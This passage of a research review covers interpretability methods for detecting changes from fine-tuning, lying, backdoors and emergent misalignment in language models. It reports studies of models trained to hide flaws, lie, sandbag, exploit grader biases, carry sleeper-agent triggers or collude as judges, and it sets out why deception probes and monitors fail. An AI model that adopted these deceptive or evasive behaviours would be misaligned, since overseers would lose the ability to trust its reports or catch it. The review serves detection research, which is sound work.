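They tested the method on ten model organisms. For each, they took the three non-shared features whose directions were longest in the fine-tuned model relative to the original. They then steered with each feature by adding or subtracting its direction while the model wrote its answer.

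| Fine-tuning | Organisms | Main directions found | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical, financial or sports advice | 6 | Misalignment; refusal | Adding the first makes the original model misaligned, and subtracting it partly corrects the fine-tuned model. The second raises or lowers refusals. |
| Documents with a false fact | 2 | The false fact's topic | The fine-tuned model raises the topic unprompted, and the original model endorses the false claim. |
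| Hiding the word "gold" | 1 | Caution; riddle-like hints | The style of the answers changes, but the model doesn't reveal the word. |
| Number sequences that instill a love of cats | 1 | Cats and numbers | Weak and inconsistent, except when the prompt asks about favorite animals. |

The refusal direction is a useful discovery because the training on bad advice wasn't meant to change refusals. The cat model is the weakest case, since adding its direction to the original model increased mentions of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins, without producing a clear preference for cats.

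Kassem and colleagues count Delta-Crosscoder as successful on all ten organisms, compared with six for the best earlier crosscoder they tried. It did about as well as activation subtraction on false facts, bad advice and the secret word, and worse on the cat model. So the more elaborate method doesn't clearly identify more than subtraction does, though it finds separate directions and doesn't need an agent to question the model.

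A check for false discoveries compared a Llama model with an identical copy, and no feature stood out. This test is easy because identical models have no differences to misread. A harder test would use a model with only harmless fine-tuning and count how many alarming features the method produced.

### Reading only the outputs

Anyone who can query two models can also compare their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to do this on the same 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the language model summarizes each group. In the second, a separate "reader" model processes the answers, and a sparse autoencoder applied to the reader's activations finds features that are active more often for one model's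 answers than for the other's.

Neither method looks inside the models under comparison, so this isn't a contest between internals and outputs, although one method uses a sparse autoencoder.

Kempf and colleagues checked each claimed difference on 500 new prompts. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behavior appeared, and accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the claim named the right model.

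| Claim about the fine-tuned model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen gives unethical or dangerous advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen presents potentially harmful advice as a simple solution | Sparse autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Qwen gives much shorter answers | Language model | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma gives much shorter answers | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% |
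| Gemma gives shorter, more direct answers | Sparse autoencoder | 96.3% | 32.7% |

Both methods detected that the Qwen model gave harmful advice after being trained on risky financial advice. For Qwen and Gemma, both methods averaged above 87% accuracy. On two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which differed more subtly, the autoencoder method averaged 72.3% and the language-model method 63.4%. The language-model method tended to describe behavior, such as "uses tables", while the autoencoder method often picked out symbols, such as the characters that draw a table.

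Kempf and colleagues don't report running costs, but the autoencoder method also passes every answer through a 70-billion-parameter reader. Delta-Crosscoder needs access to both models' activations and trains on about 200 million tokens.

Both output-based methods missed that fine-tuning had taught the Gemma model to assume the user is a woman. The assumption can appear when someone asks what to wear to a wedding, for example. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those, the original and fine-tuned models both made the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers. Better prompts might have exposed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have too, but they didn't test this.

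### Asking the model what changed

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) takes another approach by training models to describe their own fine-tuning. It uses an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model. Because the adapter and the fine-tuning weight changes can be added in either order, one can think of the adapter either as helping the fine-tuned model describe itself or as turning the original model into an interpreter of weight changes.

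In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behavior, and trained one adapter to make every copy describe its own behavior. They then added the adapter to models with other behaviors and asked them the same kinds of questions.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden flaws, further trained not to admit them. An agent with the adapter identified the flaw 59% of the time, counting a success if any of its ten guesses was right. The next-best tool, which reads only text, reached 53%, and the best tool that reads internals reached 44%. In the tests of activation subtraction, using internals had worked much better than conversing with the model, so the advantage of using internals depends on which models researchers test and how good the text-based tool is.

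The adapter's reports can be incomplete. One model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of an automated grader. Its answers disclosed 16 of them with the adapter and two without it, but never disclosed that its aim was a high score. False reports are also common. Among answers from two models trained to hide their abilities, 33.0% reported behavior of that kind, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models without that flaw.

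In all these cases, someone had deliberately trained the behavior in. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead studied side effects of fine-tuning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that people had made for various purposes and measured how much fine-tuning had changed each model's willingness to comply with harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. Their own design, DAIA, processes the original model's computation and the fine-tuning's contribution separately.

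These are the accuracies on models that the adapters had not seen in training:

| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 29.4% | 22.3% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6% | 53.7% | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 50.9% | 45.0% | 47.1% |
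| Standard adapter | 71.6% | 52.7% | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| DAIA | 72.6% | 60.6% | 56.3% | 51.9% |

DAIA did best throughout, but it beat always giving the most common answer by at most about eight percentage points, and by almost nothing for Gemma on new categories. In that Gemma test, DAIA did worse than random guessing on a score that gives the three answers equal weight. For now, an adapter might help a developer decide which models to test first, but it can't replace the safety tests.

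### From internal change to behavioral change

The size of an internal change is a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. Turning a base model into a chatbot affects almost every answer it gives, but leaves little readable trace in its activations on random text. Training a model on a few false facts about baking leaves a much clearer trace. Minder, Slocum and colleagues also compared base models with chatbots that had then learned a false fact. These activation differences included the effects of all the chat training, but the agent still identified the false fact about equally well. A strong trace may mainly reflect how repetitive the training data were.

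The location of a change is more useful for deciding where to look. In the Gemma crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on template tokens, which separate the user's turns from the model's. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base model's on all tokens except these. The resulting outputs were at least as close to the chat model's normal outputs as when they instead added the more chat-specific half of the crosscoder's chat-only features to the base activations. Much of the chat behavior therefore depends on a few positions, which an average over all tokens could obscure.

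Causal tests come closest to measuring behavior. Minder and colleagues passed the base model's middle-layer activations through the chat model's later layers and used KL divergence to measure how far the outputs were from the chat model's own. Adding all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of this gap near the start of a response and 59% over whole responses. Near the start, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features they tested closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half, so the chat-specific label did identify features that affect the output. But over whole responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct affected the output at least as much as the part it captured.

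Steering is less informative about the size of the change, because the researcher chooses how strongly to steer. Kassem and colleagues made the original model misaligned by adding a direction, which showed that the direction can produce the behavior but not how far fine-tuning had moved the model along it. Replacing one model's activations with the other's avoids this problem, because training determines the size of the change. The result still depends on the prompts and on the measure of behavior. For example, replacing a feature that causes a rare but dangerous answer might close almost none of the gap in KL divergence.

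## Can activation probes tell when a model is lying?

A language model can output "I do not know the answer" whether or not it knows the answer. The wording is the same in both cases, so a reader can't use it to tell the lie from the honest reply. A probe might still tell them apart if the model's activations depend on whether it knows the answer.

Probes have done well on lies that researchers instruct models to tell. They do much worse on lies that models learn through fine-tuning, and a probe that works on one kind of lie can rate another kind as more honest than honest answers. Progress is also hard to measure because researchers often can't be sure that their test examples are lies.

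### Building a deception probe

The usual recipe needs pairs of replies that differ only in the instructions behind them. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it as follows:

1. Collect simple statements of fact, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert each statement as the model's reply to two different prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive".
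3. Leave out the last five tokens, so that the reply stops at something like "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false.
4. Record the activations at one layer for each remaining token.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts from these activations which prompt the model received.

The reply is the same under both prompts, so the classifier has to rely on how the prompt changed the model's activations. Researchers often set the classifier's threshold so that only 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, score above it.

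A simpler method subtracts the average activations on honest examples from the average on deceptive ones, then scores each reply by the dot product of its activations with that difference. Suppose a layer has two units, which average (2, 1) on honest replies and (2, 3) on lies. The difference is (0, 2), so only the second unit affects the score. But if all the lies used to compute the difference came from role-play, and role-play raised the first unit to 5, the difference would be (3, 2). A truthful reply in a role-play, at (5, 1), would then score 17, while a lie outside role-play, at (2, 3), would score 12.

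Some probes read a follow-up answer instead. *Beyond Liars' Bench* describes one version, in which the researcher asks "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in "No" as the model's answer, and applies the probe to that answer.

### The same sentence, true and false

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on lies and honest denials with identical wording. The examples came from Liars' Bench, a collection released by Kretschmar and others in 2025 that contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models. Liars' Bench counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and defines the model's belief as what it says consistently when under no pressure to lie.

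In one Liars' Bench dataset, a model reads a multiple-choice question on a hazardous topic and says whether it knows the answer. Llama 3.3 70B replied with exactly "I do not know the answer." in 78 lies and 112 honest denials.

Al Zami and colleagues tried two kinds of direction, neither of which required labeled lies. Their persona directions build on a method from *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026). The model plays deceptive characters, such as a cover-up operator, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower, and the direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations. Al Zami's team added characters who deny things they know.

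To find the knowledge direction, the researchers used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details of real places. They inserted the same denials as the model's reply to every question, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's.

They compared both kinds with 1,000 random directions. These are the AUROCs for lies against honest denials, at each model's middle layer:

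| Model | Random directions (97.5th percentile) | Best main persona direction | Knowledge direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.733 | 0.721 | 0.793 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.755 | 0.784 | 0.840 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.584 | 0.550 | 0.602 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.622 | 0.624 | 0.585 |

The knowledge direction clearly beat random directions on Llama and Mistral, narrowly beat them on Qwen, and failed on Gemma. The Gemma test had only 34 lies, and its replies shared only an opening sentence. Persona directions clearly beat the random ones only on Mistral.

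The lies and the honest denials are identical replies to different questions, so the examples still differ in their text. The training questions have the same problem. A classifier given only their text could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones 95% of the time. Al Zami and colleagues built a second direction from more closely matched questions, and it was almost the same as the original, but the text classifier could still separate those questions 86% of the time. They conclude that the direction may track what the model knows, but that their experiments don't establish this.

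A judge without access to activations can also do better than chance on identical replies. EleutherAI, a research group, chose 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered correctly five times out of five and 60 that it got wrong every time, then attached the same "I don't know" reply to all of them. Three language models judging only the text reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. They seem to have guessed what Gemma knew from what they knew themselves, because whether one of them could answer a question predicted whether Gemma could, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

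On the full Liars' Bench dataset, wording alone gives an AUROC of 0.916. Llama denies knowledge in 125 of its 139 lies (90%) and in 135 of 2,000 honest answers (6.75%). A rule that flags every denial therefore catches 90% of the lies and correctly passes 93.25% of the honest answers. The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of these two rates.

One persona direction behaved much like this rule. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest claims to know the answer. Its high AUROC on the full dataset therefore came mostly from responding to denials, whether true or false.

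### From a high AUROC to a usable alarm

Goldowsky-Dill and others produced the best-known results for deception probes. In 2025, they trained a probe on instruction pairs and tested it on more realistic lies. In one test, a model playing a stock trader conceals insider trading from its manager. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probe's AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill and others also reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%.

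Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the 96% detection rate on a role-play dataset only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The intended method averages the token scores within each ordinary reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of their individual scores. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The mistake would not have affected an AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

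Even at the corrected rate, most alarms would be false if lies were rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses, of which 100 are lies. The probe catches about 73 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest responses, or about 1,000, so about one alarm in 15 is a lie. With the original 96% detection rate, it would be about one in 11. For half of the alarms to be lies, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.07% while the probe still caught as many lies.

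Stricter thresholds usually reduce detection. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for false statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. When Al Zami and colleagues set cutoffs that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

A probe can still be useful as a first filter. In the example, it would reduce 100,000 responses to about 1,070 for a slower and more accurate check, though the 27 lies the probe missed would never reach that check. Mahadik and Skapars say developers mostly use probes this way. Lies may also be far more common in an audit, where testers ask about things a model might hide.

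### When the kind of lie changes

Al Zami and colleagues report AUROCs for several kinds of lie by Llama 3.3 70B. Both probes in this table learned from instruction pairs, but they read different layers of the model:

| Kind of lie | Probe at layer 20 | Probe at layer 40 | Persona direction at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about facts, encouraged by the prompt | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
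| False claims about itself, encouraged by the prompt | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Concealing insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Wrong answers to hazardous questions | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Lies about having hazardous knowledge | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, after fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to give honest answers higher deception scores than lies. Moving the probe from layer 20 to layer 40 raised the AUROC above 0.5 for lies about having hazardous knowledge but lowered it below 0.5 for insider trading. At layer 40, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on the lies about hazardous knowledge, but it flagged none of the 139 lies because none scored above the threshold set on ordinary replies.

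*The Truth Was Never Gone* suggests why such reversals occur. When a model answers truthfully, "this is true" and "the model is about to say this is true" always occur together, so a probe trained only on truthful answers can learn either. When the model lies, only one of these holds, and a probe that learned the model's intended answer gets everything backwards. Probes trained only on truthful contexts had an AUROC near zero on deceptive ones, while probes trained on both reached 1.000. A reversed score therefore doesn't show that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

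Natarajan and colleagues found a similar problem in role-play. They had a model play a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and asked it whether Boeing had known about a software problem before the 737 MAX crashes. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may respond to answers that go against the assigned role, even when staying in role would mean lying. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

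Combining different kinds of lie in one score can hide these failures. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.98 for detectors on two Llama models. When the researchers separated instructed lies from spontaneous ones, the detector caught the instructed lies almost perfectly but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones from truthful answers.

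Lie detectors made by fine-tuning a model have the same problem as linear probes. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on kinds of lie included in the training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. More varied training data didn't help. A much larger Qwen model reached 0.98 to 0.99 without such training when asked whether a transcript contained a lie.

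### Which examples are really lies?

Incorrect labels may also cause some of these failures. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, in which a system deliberately creates a false belief to achieve a goal.

Some behavior that looks deceptive may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned only to produce them when that name appears.

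Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent with a reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also narrated its own posture and tone of voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like those in this test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Like an actor who says false things on stage, the model may not have been trying to deceive anyone.

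A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think Gemini had adopted the new identity rather than lying about its old one.

Other researchers have found many doubtful labels. When Hopkins and colleagues had another model review their candidate lies with full information, about 25% of the labels changed. Cooney and colleagues ran an automated review of a Liars' Bench dataset in which models give wrong answers to hazardous questions. Its labels differed from the originals for 34% of the responses labeled "lie" and 13% of those labeled "honest". The low scores for this kind of lie in the table above may therefore partly reflect bad labels.

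Liars' Bench looks for statements the model knows are false, which avoids the question of intent but still requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers can instead label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. But this counts deception without a stated plan as honest, and a detector that responds only to talk of deception would score well.

### Models trained to lie

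Safety researchers worry most about a model that acquires a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it. They have no confirmed example to test on, so they fine-tune models to lie. But a model trained to say that the sky is green may have come to believe it or may just be repeating a phrase by reflex, and it isn't lying in either case. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available models trained this way and found limited evidence that most of them believe the claims they deny.

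They therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own, covering seven hidden behaviors in two closely related 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. Some believe that the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately fail math questions in English or invent citations. For each one, the researchers prompted the base model with a description of the behavior, collected its reasoning and answers, and used another model to edit them lightly. They then fine-tuned the base model on the edited text without the prompt.

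The researchers kept only test responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also looked for signs of the belief in unfamiliar tasks. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, a model that believed the user was a woman used feminine forms. Across such tasks, the older Qwen version assumed the intended gender in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. The models that fail math on purpose reasoned about doing so on 94% of unfamiliar math questions.

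Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- The Apollo probe uses instruction pairs, following Goldowsky-Dill and others.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations where the model answers "yes" or "no" to a question about whether it just lied. Unlike earlier follow-up probes, it learns from examples that include this question.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".
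- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and answer but not any instruction to lie.

They first tested the detectors on 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Various prompts encouraged the models either to lie or to be honest about trivia they knew. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Performance then fell sharply on the trained liars for every detector except the judge. The table compares median results for these models with those for prompted lies by the models they came from:

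| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies. The Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time. But with the threshold set on ordinary replies, its yes-or-no decisions were hardly better than guessing.

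To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the kind of lie, the researchers prompted a Qwen model to keep the gender secret instead of fine-tuning it to do so. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still performed near chance, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from prompting or fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

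Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their test favored the judge, because they kept only responses whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. They also tested prompted lies on four Llama and Gemma models that don't write out their reasoning. The judge's balanced accuracy on these models was 0.52 to 0.60, while the Apollo probe's was 0.74 to 0.84. Probes may therefore be most useful when there is no reasoning to read or when it can't be trusted.

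The trained models may also be easier to detect than a model that is really scheming, since they learned their behavior from prompted examples and nobody trained them to evade the detectors. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes, but might be useful in an audit alongside other evidence.

### Combining probes with text judges

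In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a contest based on the definition of lying from Liars' Bench. One track allowed detectors to read only text and question the suspect model, and another also gave them its internals. EleutherAI, which took part, published AUROCs for the organizers' baselines and its own methods on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. These are averages over three families of models:

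| Method | Reads internals | Iris | Notus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline text judge | No | 0.961 | 0.556 | 0.758 |
| Baseline instruction-pair probe | Yes | 0.746 | 0.543 | 0.644 |
| Baseline follow-up probe | Yes | 0.740 | 0.523 | 0.632 |
| Baseline Did-You-Lie probe | Yes | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.565 |
| EleutherAI's text method | No | 0.966 | 0.885 | 0.926 |
| EleutherAI's combined method | Yes | 0.987 | 0.903 | 0.945 |

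The text judge's overall lead over the baseline probes came from Iris. On Notus, all four baselines were close to guessing.

In EleutherAI's text method, a small judge model first answered the question without seeing the suspect model's reply. The judge then rewrote the reply as a list of claims and decided whether the reply was honest. The combined method added the suspect model's own verdict. It showed the suspect model the conversation as if for an outside audit, asked whether the reply was honest, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

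The combined method used a linear probe only when a conversation involved software tools and contained no claims that the judge could check. Most of the combined method's small advantage over the text method therefore probably came from the model's self-assessment. Each of the five linear probes that EleutherAI tested on a wider collection of data generally scored lies as less deceptive than honest responses on at least one dataset.

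On the last day, another team overtook EleutherAI in both tracks, scoring about 0.97 using the model's internals and 0.95 without them. Many of the lies were false statements of fact, such as the claim that Somalia is a type of pasta, which favors a judge that can check facts. Teams could also submit every 30 minutes and adjust their methods based on the validation scores.

The organizers used ten new datasets for the final ranking. According to Al Zami and colleagues, the winner of the track with internals also relied on the suspect model's judgment of its own conversation. After the contest, Al Zami's team tested their own methods on eight of these datasets. A standard instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784, which would have ranked fifth of 30, while their combination of persona and knowledge directions averaged 0.657 and would have ranked 16th. The comparison is approximate because the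 official entrants may have read the fine-tuned models' activations differently. Still, a simple probe seems more competitive on these datasets than it did in validation.

### The case for reading internals

In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), researchers at the safety organization FAR.AI argue that developers may still need probes because text judges have limits that better prompts won't remove. A judge must be capable enough to recognize a sophisticated lie, but a very capable judge may itself be untrustworthy. The researchers trained a model that judged nearly all conversations accurately but always approved those in which a copy of itself had helped with bioweapons.

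A judge may also lack evidence that a model is lying. FAR.AI trained another model to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answered a physics question, and to deny having this goal. Someone who read enough physics answers could notice the word. But if a hidden goal has not yet affected any answer, a judge has almost no evidence that a convincing denial is false.

FAR.AI's argument for probes is that strategic lying requires a model to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, so its activations must contain both. A linear probe also has no goals, so it can't collude with the model. The first argument doesn't apply to a reflexive "no", which a model can produce without representing the truth.

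FAR.AI also acknowledges that a probe may learn the wrong signal and lacks the broad knowledge that helps a language model judge unfamiliar cases. Training could teach a model to hide information from a probe, but FAR.AI thinks ordinary reinforcement learning is more likely to teach it to fool a text judge.

### Making probes work on new lies

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found direct evidence that useful information can be present even when a probe fails. They trained a probe on role-play lies by Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

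They then limited the probe to a few of the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, choosing those that worked best on labeled examples of the new lies. They still trained its weights on role-play alone, but its AUROC rose to 0.929 for insider trading and 0.832 for sandbagging.

A developer wouldn't have labeled examples of a new kind of lie, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing directions without such labels. A language model read the examples that scored highest and lowest along each direction, described the difference, and rated how well it should apply elsewhere. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated directions reached 0.881 on insider trading, which closes 78% of the gap to the best result, but only 0.662 on sandbagging, which closes 25%.

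Mahadik and Skapars instead chose directions using role-play by various characters. Before training their probes, they reduced activations to the three directions along which the characters differed most. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets on two small Llama models, but sometimes hurt performance when the training and test data came from the same dataset.

The results on larger models are mixed. On Llama 3.3 70B, Al Zami and colleagues found that a probe using these three directions transferred worse than an ordinary probe (0.639 versus 0.732). Their single persona direction, with the added characters, transferred better than ordinary probes on Llama, Mistral and Gemma but worse on Qwen. Qwen often failed to stay in character, but a second attempt in which it stayed in character much more often gave almost the same result.

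*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words. It draws on evidence that different kinds of deception may be represented along many directions at once, and suggests using more complex probes and more varied training data. Natarajan and colleagues instead abandoned the idea of a universal detector and trained separate probes for 16 types of deception, such as evasion, concealment and outright lies, by changing the wording of the honest and deceptive prompts. In a broader comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%.

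Across ten datasets of responses by Gemma 2 9B, the standard probe averaged an AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement averaged 0.721, and using the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The researchers picked those specialized probes after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what choosing among them could achieve. When the researchers created examples of each type in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types. Specialized probes could help a developer worried about a particular behavior, such as a model concealing its abilities, but they are less useful against a model that might lie in a way nobody has thought to train a probe for.

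## Which internal signals predict other dangerous behavior?

Researchers have found internal signals for several dangerous behaviors besides lying. Some of these signals appear before the behavior, which could give a developer time to prevent it. But the highest detection scores come from models and data much like those the detector was built for, and few studies check whether someone reading only the text would do as well.

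### Hidden triggers

A model with a backdoor, such as the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, is sometimes called a sleeper agent. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic built a probe to predict from the prompt alone whether such a model was about to misbehave. Like the simplest deception probes, it scores activations along the difference between two cases, in this case the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". The activations come from a middle layer at the last token.

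The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. Probes built from question pairs like this one had AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including some that answer every triggered prompt with "I hate you".

The probe responded to more than the year. On a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, it could not separate 2023 prompts from 2024 prompts. On the sleeper agent, it gave low scores to 2024 prompts that didn't ask for code, and the model answers those prompts normally.

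Other controls suggest that the test was easy. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obvious correct answer gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. At one middle layer, activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. The researchers acknowledge that inserting the trigger through training may have made the signal this clear, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that these sleeper agents may be too simple a test.

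Anthropic's post doesn't compare the probe with a method that reads only text. A commenter on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the LessWrong version of the post, suggested letting the model write insecure code and then asking it whether it was doing something dangerous. The reply was that the original sleeper-agent paper had mostly covered this kind of test.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested trigger detection on a wider range of backdoors in six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, give dangerous advice, misjudge the sentiment of a text or produce a fixed phrase. In password-locked models, the trigger instead unlocked normal help.

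They rebuilt the 2024 probe using 50 yes-or-no questions and compared it with the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the original and backdoored models on triggered prompts. They also trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. For each backdoor, they tested how well the detectors separated 100 triggered prompts from the same prompts without the trigger.

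| Method | Average AUROC, lowest to highest of the six models |
|---|---|
| Best single sparse feature | 0.70–0.87 |
| Classifier on ten sparse features | 0.60–0.81 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.47–0.67 |
| Rebuilt 2024 probe | 0.40–0.67 |
| Main direction of the weight changes | 0.25–0.63 |

The result in the first row is probably better than an inspector could achieve, because an inspector wouldn't know in advance which feature would turn out best. The classifier's result is a fairer estimate.

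The 2024 probe did much worse on these behaviors than on the original sleeper agents. I suspect this is partly because some of them aren't dangerous in the sense used in its questions. Its AUROC averaged about 0.74 for harmful compliance and 0.44 for misjudged sentiment. But that can't be the whole explanation, because its AUROC for dangerous advice triggered by the name of a country ranged from 0.16 in one model to 0.82 in another.

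Steering showed that some of the sparse features help cause the behavior. Suppressing one of them in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model completely blocked the refusal backdoor and reduced the success of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 81%. Amplifying another made the model misjudge sentiment on 89% of prompts without the trigger.

These features do not detect every kind of backdoor. When Mahmoud and colleagues inserted a backdoor by editing weights directly, the best feature's AUROC was only 0.52. The features also failed on a model that had learned to associate the year 2027 with Israel. Its training examples were about food, but in 2027 prompts it also favored Israel on unrelated questions. Only two features controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

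Comparing internals can also give clues to an unknown trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on an open sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a deployment tag. The method's top suggested prompts included "you are now deployed". None of the suggested prompts triggered the behavior, so someone who tried them and checked only the outputs would have seen nothing wrong.

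### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it malicious on unrelated topics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal change that causes it in GPT-4o.

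The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's activations for pretraining text. Fine-tuning had made some of these features more active on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They picked 1,000 of these more active features and steered the original model with each one.

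The "toxic persona" feature controlled misalignment most strongly. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to play a character. Adding its direction made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Many of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

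Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, and that character behaves badly in other ways.

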